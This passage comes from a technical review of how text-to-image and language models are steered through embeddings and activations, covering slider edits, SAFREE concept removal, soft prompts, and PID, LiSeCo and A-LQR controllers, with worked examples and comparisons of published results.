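Edit success is the increase in an automatic score for how well the image shows the requested attribute. The fairest comparison is between the embedding edit and Flux Slider, which use the same generator and performed about equally well. The lower rows differ in editing model as well as slider. On Qwen-Image-Edit, the editing model first makes the full change from a written instruction, and the vector then weakens it, so the score of 0.63 is probably due more to the editing model than to the vector.

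Ekin and Gandelsman measure continuity with Monotonic Increment Deviation (MID), where lower is better. They generate six images at evenly spaced strengths. For each of the five steps between images, they calculate p, the step's share of the total change in the attribute, and q, its share of the total visual change. MID is half the sum of |p − q| over the five steps. If the steps contribute 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30% of the change in smile but 20% each of the visual change, MID is 0.2.

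MID is a weak test of whether moving the slider halfway produces half a smile. A slider that made no change for four steps and the whole change in the fifth would get a perfect score of 0, because both kinds of change would occur together. MID also doesn't measure the direction of each change, so a smile that grew and then shrank could score well too. FluxSpace has the best MID in the table and the lowest edit success.

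Later work suggests that smooth control remains difficult. *SliderEdit++* (2026) introduced a separate benchmark, on which existing sliders often changed the image abruptly or interfered with one another. Its method, which trains for smoothness, even progress and separation between attributes, beat the best earlier method by 18.5% overall. *Text Slider* (2025) compared a trained slider with plain addition in the text embedding and found that addition worked but changed the image less at the same settings.

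### Removing a direction

Embedding edits can also remove a concept. SAFREE, which Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) designed for image and video generators, starts from a list of phrases for an unwanted concept, such as nudity. The embeddings of these phrases span a subspace, the set of all their linear combinations.

To find the words responsible, SAFREE deletes each token of the prompt in turn and averages the vectors of the rest. If deleting a token leaves the average unusually far from the unwanted subspace, that token was pulling the prompt towards it. SAFREE flags a token when this distance is more than 1% above the mean distance for the other tokens. It then replaces the token's vector p with

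P_I · (I − P_C) · p

Here I − P_C removes the part of the vector that lies in the unwanted subspace, and P_I brings the result back into the space spanned by the prompt's own embeddings. For example, if the unwanted concept lay along the first axis, I − P_C would turn (3, 2) into (0, 2). Replacing flagged tokens with blank embeddings also blocked many attacks, but image quality was worse.

SAFREE uses the edited embedding for only some of the denoising steps. The cut-off is

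t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

where p_proj is the projected prompt and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The more the projection changes the prompt's direction, the longer the filter stays on, but the formula can only give values between 5 and 8.8. Yoon and colleagues call this "self-validating" filtering. It is nevertheless feedforward control, since the cut-off depends only on the prompt and is known before the first denoising step. SAFREE also has a part that works inside the generator, where it weakens some of the coarse features that the edited prompt has strengthened. In their tests, however, the projection alone accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks.

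The flagging rule compares tokens within one prompt, so it can miss a prompt in which every word contributes equally to the unwanted meaning. *CGCE* (2025) also found that with T5, a text encoder that many newer generators use, SAFREE removed the concept only partly even when it projected every token.

Removing a concept is probably harder than adding one, because adding it takes only one working direction, while removing it means deleting every direction that carries it. Consistent with this, Ekin and Gandelsman's direction for "smile" was almost perpendicular to SAEdit's, with a cosine similarity of 0.03, so deleting either one would leave the other nearly intact.

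### Learned continuous prompts

For language models, the usual form of embedding control is the learned continuous prompt, or soft prompt. A researcher adds a few vectors to the model's input, runs the model on examples with known answers, and adjusts the vectors by gradient descent until those answers become likely, keeping the model's weights fixed. This avoids searching over strings of words. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best such string is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

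In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vector for each text and found that Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector. They counted a passage as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly, given the correct text before each one. For random words, which the model cannot guess from context, the limit was 792 tokens.

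Soft prompts can also replace some training. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took models that developers had improved at mathematics, coding or agent tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. They trained 256 input vectors to make the original model answer like the improved one. In 22 of 23 cases, the vectors recovered at least 90% of the improvement. On a benchmark of software repairs, Qwen3-32B solved 24.9% of the tasks without the soft prompt and 45.65% with it, while the improved model solved 44.05%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best version of each prompt using the same benchmarks.

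Soft prompts still cannot produce every output. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, searched for prompts that make a model assign chosen probabilities to the next token. Soft prompts generally came closer to the target distribution than ordinary tokens did, but both had trouble when the target was neither nearly certain nor nearly uniform.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) show one reason learned vectors can do more than ordinary tokens, using small networks trained to predict coin flips. The training coins had every possible bias, and the target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six ordinary tokens amount to six example flips. After one head in six flips, an ideal predictor estimates the chance of heads at (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25%, and its estimate still shifts with each new flip. Six learned vectors, called a soft prompt, made the network's predictions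 optimal, which no sequence of six flips could do. But when the target was an even mixture of two coins, with biases of 20% and 80%, soft prompts failed and changing the weights worked. Evidence that points to one coin rules out the other, so a prompt can select a task from the training data more easily than it can create a new combination.

The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this account if reinforcement learning mainly strengthened habits the original model already had. In one maths model, the soft prompt made words such as "But" and "Check" more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely, so the model questioned its intermediate results more often. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the original model's next-token predictions and those of the reinforcement-learned model. Written instructions to check each result closed at most 2.1% of that gap.

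The drawback is that people cannot easily read such a prompt. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) found that the words nearest to a prompt's vectors can be disconnected from what the prompt does. Zhang and colleagues examined six models and found that 84% to 100% of the vectors were still closest to the token from which training had started, even though in five of the models they had moved far from it. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a language model to describe soft prompts in words. When used as prompts, the descriptions kept 32% of the original performance on average. A developer can test what a soft prompt does, but reading a translation is therefore a poor way to check it for unwanted instructions.

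### Once generation has begun

A fixed embedding can have different effects at different points in an answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the answer's tokens mostly get information directly from the soft prompt, and that this information differs between tokens. When they gave every token the same average information at one layer, the share of the prompt's effect that remained fell from 80% to 28%. The model's response to the prompt therefore varies with the text so far, but nothing compares that text with a setpoint.

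Image generators can vary the strength of the edit from step to step. For local edits on FLUX.1-dev, Ekin and Gandelsman use a strength of (t/T)·α at step t of T, so with 30 steps and α = 60, the strength is 6 at step 3 and 60 at the end. The early steps can then settle the layout before the smile appears. This schedule is also feedforward, because the strength at step 15 is the same whether or not the face is already smiling.

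*FreeSliders* (2025) tested a version that switches from the neutral text embedding to an edited one at a chosen step. The changes were often smooth, but control was coarser and less robust than with its main method, which computes noise predictions for a neutral, a positive and a negative prompt at every step and adjusts the prediction directly. *FlowSlider* (2026) also acts on the update to the image, splitting it into a part that preserves the original and a part that makes the edit. Such corrections can vary with the partly generated image, but they become feedback only if the system also measures how far that image is from the target.

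## Is adding a steering vector to the activations feedback?

An edited embedding acts once, before the first layer, whereas a researcher can add a steering vector at every layer, which makes feedback between layers possible. Researchers disagree about whether the common steering methods use feedback. Nguyen and colleagues classify these methods as proportional feedback controllers, while Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, call them open-loop. The answer depends on when a method measures the error and on which activations it measures it.

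### Three ways to use a direction

The methods in dispute all use the kind of steering vector described earlier, a difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. The vector at layer k, r(k), points from the source prompts, which lack the desired property, to the target prompts, which have it.

Activation addition, often shortened to ActAdd, is the plain addition of such a vector at strength λ:

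x → x + λ·r

Directional ablation removes the direction instead. The researcher scales r to length 1 and subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

x → x − r·(rᵀx)

The number rᵀx is the activation's feature strength. In the earlier toy case, the vector from rude to polite was (2, 0). With λ = 0.5, addition turns (1.5, 4) into (2.5, 4) and (−2, 4) into (−1, 4), so it moves both by the same amount. Ablation uses the same direction scaled to (1, 0) and turns both activations into (0, 4), so it moves each by a different amount.

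A complication arises when a researcher steers at several layers. A vector for layer 5 that comes from the unsteered model ignores what steering at layers 1 to 4 has already changed. Mean Activation Transport (Mean-AcT) deals with this by computing the vectors in sequence:

1. Run both sets of prompts to the first layer and compute r there.
2. Add λ·r to the activations of the source prompts and pass the steered activations through the next layer.
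3. Compute a new r from the target activations and the steered source activations.
4. Continue to the last layer and store all the vectors.

When someone later uses the model, it adds the stored vectors with the same formula as activation addition.

### Layers as time

Nguyen and colleagues treat each layer as a time step of the controller. The setpoint at layer k is the average activation on the target prompts. The error e(k) equals r(k), the difference between the setpoint and the average activation on the steered source prompts. The added correction, Kp·e(k), is therefore proportional to the error, with gain Kp.

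To follow the error through the network, they approximate each layer by its Jacobian A, the matrix that says how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. The correction u passes through the layer along with the activation, which gives

e(k+1) = A·e(k) − A·u(k) + w(k)

The disturbance w comes partly from the curvature that the approximation ignores and partly from averaging over different prompts. Suppose one pair of prompts has an error of 1.5 and the layer passes on all of it, while another has an error of 0.5 and the layer passes on 80% of it. The average error is 1 and the average share passed on is 90%, so multiplying the averages gives an error of 0.90 after the layer. The true average is (1.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.95, and the difference of 0.05 is part of w.

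With u = Kp·e, the equation becomes

e(k+1) = A(1 − Kp)·e(k) + w

In a single dimension with A = 0.9, Kp = 0.5 and w = 0.1 at every layer, an initial error of 1 falls to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.26, then levels off at a steady-state error of 0.1/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.18. A gain of 1 cancels the whole measured error at each layer and leaves an error of 0.1, from the latest w. Gains above 1 overcorrect. If M is the largest factor by which any layer can stretch an error, the analysis guarantees stability for gains between 1 − 1/M and 1 + 1/M.

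This derivation fits sequential Mean-AcT well, but not vectors computed from an unsteered model. In the example, the unsteered error stays at 1, since 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. If a researcher measured that error in advance and added half of it at every layer, the errors would be 0.55, 0.15 and −0.22, and would eventually approach −3.5. Nguyen and colleagues count this as proportional control too, but the researcher computes the vectors without accounting for earlier corrections, so there is no feedback loop even at that stage. In practice, activation addition avoids most of this accumulation by acting only at selected layers or with a small λ.

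### Adding memory and damping

PID Steering, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, takes its name from the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a standard industrial controller:

u(k) = Kp·e(k) + Ki·[e(0) + … + e(k−1)] + Kd·[e(k) − e(k−1)]

The integral term adds up the errors from earlier layers, so it can keep correcting after the current error has reached zero. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. The table continues the example with Kp at 0.5, an initial error of 1, and the first change in the error, at layer 0, set to zero.

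| Ki | Kd | Error after settling | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | None |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.106 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.113 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.78 |

An integral gain of 0.1 removes the steady-state error but causes overshoot, because the sum of the errors grows while the error is positive and can shrink only once the error is negative. The error crosses zero at the fourth layer and doesn't return to within 0.01 of zero until the seventeenth.

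The derivative term is supposed to damp this overshoot. It does so with the larger integral gain, but with the smaller gain it makes the overshoot slightly worse, because it slows the early fall in the error and so the sum grows more. If the controller treats the error before layer 0 as zero, the derivative term gives an extra push at the start and the overshoot drops to 0.096. Nguyen and colleagues have a theorem that the derivative term never increases the first overshoot, but its proof assumes that both controllers reach the peak with the same history of errors. The derivative term changes that history, so the theorem doesn't hold in general.

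They also give a condition for stability with an integral term:

q + M·Ki < 1

Here q is the largest factor by which A(1 − Kp) can multiply an error. In the example, q is 0.45 and M is 0.9, so a Ki of 0.1 gives 0.54 and a Ki of 0.5 gives 0.90. If the condition holds, the loop stays stable with a small enough derivative gain.

The condition restricts only the size of each layer's effect, which isn't quite enough to guarantee stability. If A were −0.9, so that every layer reversed the error, the first set of gains would still give 0.54, but the error would grow by about 6% per layer. The published proof misses this case because the equation that determines stability has a wrong sign. Reversal is probably rare in practice, since Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that errors at different layers of an unsteered model point in broadly the same direction. Even so, the integral gain Ki must stay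 small. They put its limit at 0.1355 for Gemma-2-2B with Kp = 1, which implies that M is about 7.4. A layer of a real model can therefore multiply some errors by far more than the 0.9 in the example.

Integral action also can't cancel every disturbance. The correction passes through the layer, so it can cancel only disturbances in directions the layer can produce. Suppose a layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.9 and the second by 0, and w = (0.1, 0.2). The integral term can remove the 0.1, but the 0.2, which Nguyen and colleagues call unmatched, returns at every layer whatever the controller adds. Transformer layers add their result to what was there before, so they probably multiply few directions by 0. A bigger problem may be that A and w change from layer to layer. The integral term then lags behind the correct value, and a model with a few dozen layers gives it little time to catch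 up.

Nguyen and colleagues tested these predictions on a network of 150 layers with random weights and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They tracked how much of the average error still pointed in its initial direction. As predicted, this part levelled off above zero under proportional control. Adding the integral term made it fall well below zero before recovering, and adding the derivative term as well made it fall less far. The measure excludes error at right angles to the initial error, so a value of zero doesn't mean the activations had reached their target.

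### Toxicity and image styles

To test PID Steering on text, Nguyen and colleagues built it into Mean-AcT and called the result PID-AcT. They had two models continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw out offensive text, and used a classifier to count the toxic continuations. They also measured side effects using perplexity, which is how poorly the steered model predicts a set of Wikipedia sentences (lower is better), and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. ITI-C is the strongest competing method that isn't a version of activation transport.

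| Method | Gemma2-2B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU | Llama3-8B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1 | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| ActAdd | 3.96% | 14.69 | 53.0 | 5.57% | 9.71 | 65.5 |
| ITI-C | 0.74% | 14.90 | 52.6 | 1.60% | 9.48 | 64.7 |
| Mean-AcT, not sequential | 1.12% | 14.53 | 51.7 | 1.78% | 9.36 | 64.4 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.68% | 14.92 | 51.8 | 1.21% | 9.83 | 64.2 |
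| PID-AcT | 0.51% | 15.22 | 51.3 | 0.72% | 9.56 | 64.5 |

PID-AcT reduced toxicity about eightfold on both models. With a stricter judge, Llama3-8B-Instruct, the reductions were smaller, from 13.4% to 2.9% for Gemma2-2B and from 15.0% to 4.4% for Llama3-8B. PID-AcT still came first with this judge.

The last three rows show where the improvement came from. For Gemma2-2B, computing the vectors in sequence lowered toxicity by 0.44 percentage points, and the integral and derivative terms lowered it by another 0.17. For Llama3-8B, the reductions were 0.57 and 0.49 points. Taking earlier corrections into account therefore helped at least as much as adding the integral and derivative terms. The extra 0.17 points for Gemma2-2B amount to about two continuations in a thousand, less than the typical variation of 0.21 points between runs. Its low toxicity also came with the highest perplexity and the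 lowest MMLU score of all the methods tested on that model.

A sweep over the gains on the same model supports the general account of each term's effect. Toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain Ki rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. High integral gains made the results unstable, particularly with no proportional term, and a small derivative term made the results steadier.

Nguyen and colleagues steered the image model FLUX.1 Schnell, a version of FLUX that needs only four denoising steps, towards a cyberpunk or steampunk style. They computed the vectors from 2,048 image captions with and without added phrases in that style, and tested strengths from 0 to 1 on another 512 captions. Cyberpunk appeared as faint neon accents at a strength of about 0.2 and as vivid neon lighting by 0.5. From 0.8 the style dominated the picture, although the subject usually remained recognisable.

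An automatic classifier found more of the requested style with PID-AcT than with Mean-AcT at strengths from 0.4 to 0.8, but the PID-AcT images matched their captions slightly less well. Scaling up the same vector would have both effects, and PID-AcT's extra terms can make its vectors longer. A fairer test would compare the two methods at settings where the images match the captions equally well. In this experiment the loop again ran over layers while the researchers computed the vectors, and nothing measured the style of the image as it was being generated.

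### Replaying the corrections

Skifstad and colleagues object that PID Steering relies on signals computed offline, which makes it "effectively" open-loop. Every vector is fixed before the user types a prompt. It is like recording a heater's settings for a week under a thermostat, then replaying them with the thermostat disconnected. The settings suit an average week, but they don't change when someone opens a window.

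To see how much is lost in the one-dimensional example, suppose w was 0.1 for the prompts used to compute the vectors but is 0.3 for a new user's prompt. The table gives the errors after settling, with Kp = 0.5 and, where there is an integral term, Ki = 0.1.

| Controller | w = 0.1, as in the recording | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Proportional, replayed | 0.18 | 2.18 |
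| Proportional and integral, replayed | 0 | 2.00 |
| Proportional, live | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Proportional and integral, live | 0 | 0 |

On prompts like those in the recording, the replayed controllers are indistinguishable from the live ones. On the new prompt, the replayed integral controller does far worse than even a live proportional one. Its correction still cancels the old disturbance of 0.1 but does not respond to the additional 0.2, which accumulates from layer to layer.

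The guarantees of stability and zero steady-state error therefore apply to the average over the researcher's prompts, not to an individual user's prompt. Even on the researcher's prompts, the average error can be zero when steering overshoots on half of them and undershoots on the rest.

Replaying a fixed vector also has advantages, because it cannot oscillate in response to measurements and adds almost no computation. On one graphics card, Skifstad and colleagues measured about 47 tokens per second for Llama-3-8B both without steering and with activation addition, and 35 with a controller that measured the activations at every layer.

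### Measuring during the run

That controller is Setpoint-PID (S-PID), which Skifstad and colleagues built as an online counterpart to PID Steering. (Their main proposal, A-LQR, also predicts how a correction will affect later layers.) At each layer, S-PID measures the feature strength of the latest token's activation and compares it with a target:

error(k) = c·μ(k) − v(k)ᵀx(k)

Here μ(k) is the length of the difference of averages at layer k, v(k) is the same difference scaled to length 1, and c sets how strongly to steer. Multiplying by μ(k) adapts the target to each layer, since activations are larger in some layers than in others. In the toy case, μ is 2, so c = 1.5 gives a target of 3. An activation of (1.5, 4) has an error of 1.5, and one of (3.5, 4) has an error of −0.5. In the second case, a proportional correction would reduce the feature, but activation addition would increase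 it further. A PID controller turns the measured errors into corrections.

Skifstad and colleagues ran PID-AcT and S-PID on the same toxicity test, with five rounds of 1,000 prompts. The figures in brackets are perplexities, which here measure how well another model, Mistral 7B, predicts the generated text. Very high values usually mean the text has become incoherent.

| Model | No steering | ActAdd | Mean-AcT | PID-AcT | S-PID |
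|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40% (8.9) | 1.36% (23.3) | 0.18% (31.9) | 1.50% (12.7) | 0.04% (192) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% (9.0) | 1.10% (11.4) | 0.50% (8.7) | 0.86% (8.2) | 0.80% (11.7) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% (9.0) | 2.86% (10.0) | 0.04% (23.0) | 0.34% (12.7) | 0.66% (376) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% (6.7) | 0.56% (12.6) | 0.72% (7.9) | 0.70% (7.6) | 0.66% (8.1) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26% (8.3) | 4.10% (8.9) | 0.78% (8.0) | 0.96% (7.9) | 0.20% (8.8) |
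| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% (8.3) | 0.16% (10.8) | 3.64% (10.0) | 3.52% (9.0) | 0.60% (8.2) |

On Qwen-2.5-14B, PID-AcT left toxicity slightly higher than it was without steering, while S-PID, which uses live measurement, reduced it to 0.60% and produced more predictable text. This large gap may have more to do with a poor set of vectors than with the absence of feedback, because PID-AcT is built on Mean-AcT, which also failed on this model. Activation addition, with fixed vectors, reached 0.16%, although the model's MMLU score dropped from 79 to 61. Linear-AcT, a relative of Mean-AcT that also needs no setpoint or PID loop, reached 0.78% with almost no loss on MMLU.

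Results on the other models were mixed. S-PID was clearly better on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the differences between S-PID and PID-AcT were much smaller than the variation between rounds, and plain Mean-AcT did better than both on Gemma-2-2B. On the two remaining models, S-PID's perplexity was so high that its toxicity scores mean little, because a classifier can easily rate gibberish as harmless.

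The table also weakens the case for PID-AcT's extra terms. Nguyen and colleagues found that PID-AcT did better than Mean-AcT on Gemma2-2B, but Skifstad and colleagues found the reverse. Across their six models, PID-AcT had lower toxicity than Mean-AcT only on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, by 0.02 and 0.12 points. PID-AcT's perplexity was much lower on the two smallest Llama and Qwen models, so Mean-AcT's low toxicity there probably came partly from steering too hard. Each team tuned the methods itself, and which of two such similar methods does better seems to depend on the tuning.

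S-PID leads more consistently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by giving only noncommittal answers.

| Model | No steering | PID-AcT | S-PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.2 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41.6 | 48.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5 | 44.7 | 60.2 |
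| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 53.3 | 61.5 |

The table leaves out Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B because the published PID-AcT scores for the two models are identical, including the margins of error, so at least one row is probably a copying mistake. On the four models shown, S-PID gained 4 to 16 points over PID-AcT and lost 2 to 4 points on MMLU.

Even these results don't isolate the effect of feedback, because the methods also differ in their targets. PID-AcT steers toward the average activation of the target prompts, whereas S-PID controls a single direction, and raising c can set its target well beyond that average. A better experiment would record S-PID's corrections, average them over many prompts and apply the averages to new prompts. If S-PID still did better than these fixed corrections, the advantage would come from responding to the individual prompt.

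A separate sweep over c shows that live measurement of a feature does not protect the quality of the text. On highly toxic prompts, Gemma-2-2B produced toxic text 33% of the time without steering, 4.5% with c = 1 and 0% with c = 2. The text was about as varied as before at c = 1, but at c = 2 the share of distinct word pairs fell from 62% to 26%, a sign of heavy repetition. On Qwen-2.5-3B it fell from 63% to 9%. The sensor measures only feature strength, so the loop kept correcting towards its target while the text got worse.

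### Two meanings of feedback

The disagreement largely disappears once the preparation of the vectors and their use are kept apart.

| Method | Whose activations determine the correction? | Does it respond to the current prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| ActAdd, vectors from an unsteered model | The researcher's prompts, before steering | No |
| Sequential Mean-AcT, PID-AcT | The researcher's prompts, after steering at earlier layers | No |
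| Directional ablation | The current prompt | Yes |
| S-PID | The current prompt | Yes |

Nguyen and colleagues are right that sequential Mean-AcT and PID-AcT use feedback to compute their vectors. At each layer, the researcher measures the error that remains after the earlier corrections and uses it to choose the next one. During generation, however, both methods are open-loop, as Skifstad and colleagues maintain, because nobody measures an error on the user's prompt. Activation addition with vectors from an unsteered model doesn't use feedback at either stage.

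Directional ablation is the only one of the older methods that uses feedback. Its direction is fixed in advance, but the amount it subtracts equals the current activation's feature strength. This makes it a proportional controller with a setpoint of zero and a gain of 1. Nguyen and colleagues therefore classify it correctly, but for the wrong reason. The relevant error is the feature strength of the user's activation, not the difference between two averages, as they claim.

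Live feedback can also update less often than once per layer. *Closing the Loop* distinguishes a "spatial" PID controller for a music model from a "temporal" one, which readjusts the steering strength at every generation step. The model's activations pass through a filter that keeps only the strongest features, so a weak correction disappears. The temporal controller's integral term accumulates the error until the correction is strong enough to pass the filter.

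*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Earlier work set selected neurons to a constant value, which often made the robot fail at its task because the value didn't adjust as the situation changed. The closed-loop version measures an error at every time step. To make the robot move higher, for instance, it sets a target of twice the initial height and adjusts the neurons according to how far the robot is below that target. Because the loop corrects the activations using the measured movement, it doesn't have to use feature strength as a stand-in for the result.

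## What does a controller gain by measuring activations and predicting the layers ahead?

A controller that measures an activation while the model runs still needs a rule for the size and direction of its correction. LiSeCo bases the correction on the current layer alone, whereas A-LQR also accounts for how later layers will change it.

### The smallest push across a boundary

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, use a linear probe at each layer. To estimate, say, the probability that the text is toxic, it combines the activation x with learned weights w:

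score = sigmoid(wᵀx)

The developer chooses the highest permitted score, p. The sigmoid equals p when its input is b = ln(p/(1 − p)), so the permitted activations all lie on one side of a flat boundary, wᵀx = b. On that side LiSeCo adds nothing. On the other side it adds

u = w · (b − wᵀx) / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Take w = (3, 4) and p = 0.5, so that ‖w‖² = 25 and b = 0. An activation of (−1, 0.5) gives wᵀx = −1 and a score of 0.27, so LiSeCo leaves it alone. An activation of (1, 0.5) gives wᵀx = 5 and a score of 0.993. The push is −5/25 times (3, 4), or (−0.6, −0.8), and the new activation, (0.4, −0.3), lies exactly on the boundary.

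The push above is the shortest that reaches the boundary, because a push has to lower wᵀx by 5 and any part perpendicular to w adds length without changing wᵀx. It has length 1, whereas a push along the first coordinate alone would need length 1.67. A stricter limit requires a longer push in the same direction. With p = 0.01, for example, b is −4.6 and the length is 1.92.

At a limit of 0.5, LiSeCo's formula matches directional ablation along w, except that LiSeCo applies it only on the forbidden side. A developer can also set a minimum score, and LiSeCo then pushes activations up when their score falls below it.

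### What LiSeCo guarantees

The formula guarantees that, after the push, the probe's score at that layer is within the permitted range, however accurate the probe is. Cheng and Amo Alonso checked this with narrow ranges between 0 and 1 on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and the scores fell within those ranges.

The guarantee would extend to the text only if the probe's score equalled the score the finished text would receive, for every possible activation. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that this condition is sufficient and acknowledge that it rarely holds. Their probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity in the middle layers, just over 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for telling English from Spanish. These figures are for activations from ordinary text, and a push can move an activation into a region where the probe had no training examples.

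Lowering the permitted score steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative continuations, but even the strictest settings did not remove them all. Steering the models to continue English prompts in Spanish worked much better. A separate classifier gave the text from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B an average probability of about 0.99 of being Spanish. On prompts unlike the probe's training data, the results depended on the model. For snippets of computer code, the average probability was 0.93 for Mistral-7B but 0.29 for Gemma-2-2B, which often wrote in other Romance languages such as Portuguese. The probe was trained only on English and Spanish, so it may not distinguish Spanish from Portuguese.

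The choice of layers also mattered. On Mistral-7B, controlling a single middle layer gave a probability of 0.57, while controlling every layer from the eighth onwards gave 0.99. Adding the earliest layers brought no benefit and raised perplexity from 11.8 to 41.8, possibly because those layers are still building a representation of the meaning.

Cheng and Amo Alonso started with the problem of minimising the total squared size of the pushes over all the layers, taking into account how each layer transforms the activation. Solving it exactly would have required working backwards through the network for every token, and because the layers are nonlinear, there would still have been no guarantee of finding the best solution. They therefore solved a separate problem for each layer, which keeps the guarantee about the probe's scores but may make the pushes larger in total than necessary. For example,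 a layer can carry an activation back over the boundary, and LiSeCo then has to push it again.

### A cost for error and a cost for effort

A-LQR stands for Activation-LQR. LQR, the linear quadratic regulator, is a standard method from the 1960s for controlling a system that behaves approximately linearly. It needs a measurement, a target, a model of the system and a cost function.

As in S-PID, the measurement at layer k is the feature strength v(k)ᵀx(k) and the target is c·μ(k). The model of the plant consists of one Jacobian A(k) per layer, which Skifstad and colleagues compute at the average activation on the target prompts. If e(k) is the error before layer k and u(k) is the push added after it, the linear model predicts

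e(k+1) = A(k)·e(k) − u(k)

The cost adds up the squared errors and the squared pushes. In one dimension it is

J = q_T·e(last)² + the sum over earlier layers of [q·e(k)² + r·u(k)²]

Raising q or q_T makes the controller more aggressive, and raising r makes it more reluctant to disturb the activations. The regulator finds the best gains by starting at the last layer, where S = q_T, and working backwards:

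K(k) = A(k)·S(k+1) / (S(k+1) + r)

S(k) = q + A(k)²·r·S(k+1) / (S(k+1) + r)

S(k) is the lowest cost the controller can achieve from layer k onward if the error at layer k is 1. The gain at an earlier layer depends on later layers through S(k).

Suppose the first of two layers passes the error on unchanged and the second triples it. Only the final error is penalised, with the same weight as effort, so q = 0 and q_T = r = 1. Working backwards from the final error gives K(2) = 3·1/2 = 1.5, S(2) = 9·1/2 = 4.5 and K(1) = 4.5/5.5 = 0.82. If the initial error is 1, the first push is 0.82 and leaves 0.18. The second layer triples this to 0.55, and the second push, 1.5 × 0.18 = 0.27, leaves a final error of 0.27.

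A short-sighted controller weighs each push only against the error immediately after it. With the same costs, each of its pushes removes half of the current error. The table compares the two controllers and also includes a case in which the second layer halves the error instead.

| Second layer multiplies the error by | Controller | First push | Second push | Total push | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
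| 3 | Short-sighted | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Regulator | 0.82 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | Short-sighted | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | Regulator | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

When the second layer amplifies the error, the regulator pushes harder at first but less in total, because each unit of error removed before that layer would have become three units after it. When the second layer shrinks the error, the regulator applies little correction at first because the layer itself removes part of the error. The final error is slightly larger, but the regulator uses about half the effort.

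### Measuring in one direction and pushing in another

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so A, S and K are matrices, and the division by S + r becomes a matrix inverse. The control law is

u(k) = (c·μ(k) − v(k)ᵀx(k)) · K(k)·v(k)

The bracket is the measured shortfall in feature strength. The push is proportional to it but points along K(k)·v(k), which can differ from v(k).

Suppose v = (1, 0) and the second layer adds three times the second coordinate to the first. If errors and pushes in both coordinates count equally, the best first push against an error of (1, 0) is (0.11, 0.22), which is mostly in the second coordinate, where v doesn't measure. The second layer then turns the remaining error of (0.89, −0.22) into (0.22, −0.22). A push of the same length along v would have left an error of (0.75, 0). *Represented but Not Used* (2026) separates measurement from action more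 completely in language-model agents, where a trained readout identifies the preferred action and a different edit, possibly at another layer, steers the model towards it.

Computing Jacobians for every new token would be far too slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute the gains once and reuse them for every prompt. The controller therefore measures activations as the model runs but relies on predictions fixed in advance. On Llama-3-8B, A-LQR generated 34 tokens per second, about the same as S-PID, so the prediction adds almost no delay. Skifstad and colleagues stored the full gain matrices, which took up about 2 gigabytes for this model. Steering a single feature would require storing only the vector K(k)·v(k) for each layer, since neither K(k) nor v(k) changes during the run.

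A-LQR steers a feature toward a target, while LiSeCo keeps it within a permitted range. Like S-PID, A-LQR reduces a feature that already exceeds the target, so with a modest c it could make an unusually polite reply less polite. LiSeCo with only an upper limit on rudeness would leave that reply unchanged.

### Are the layers linear enough?

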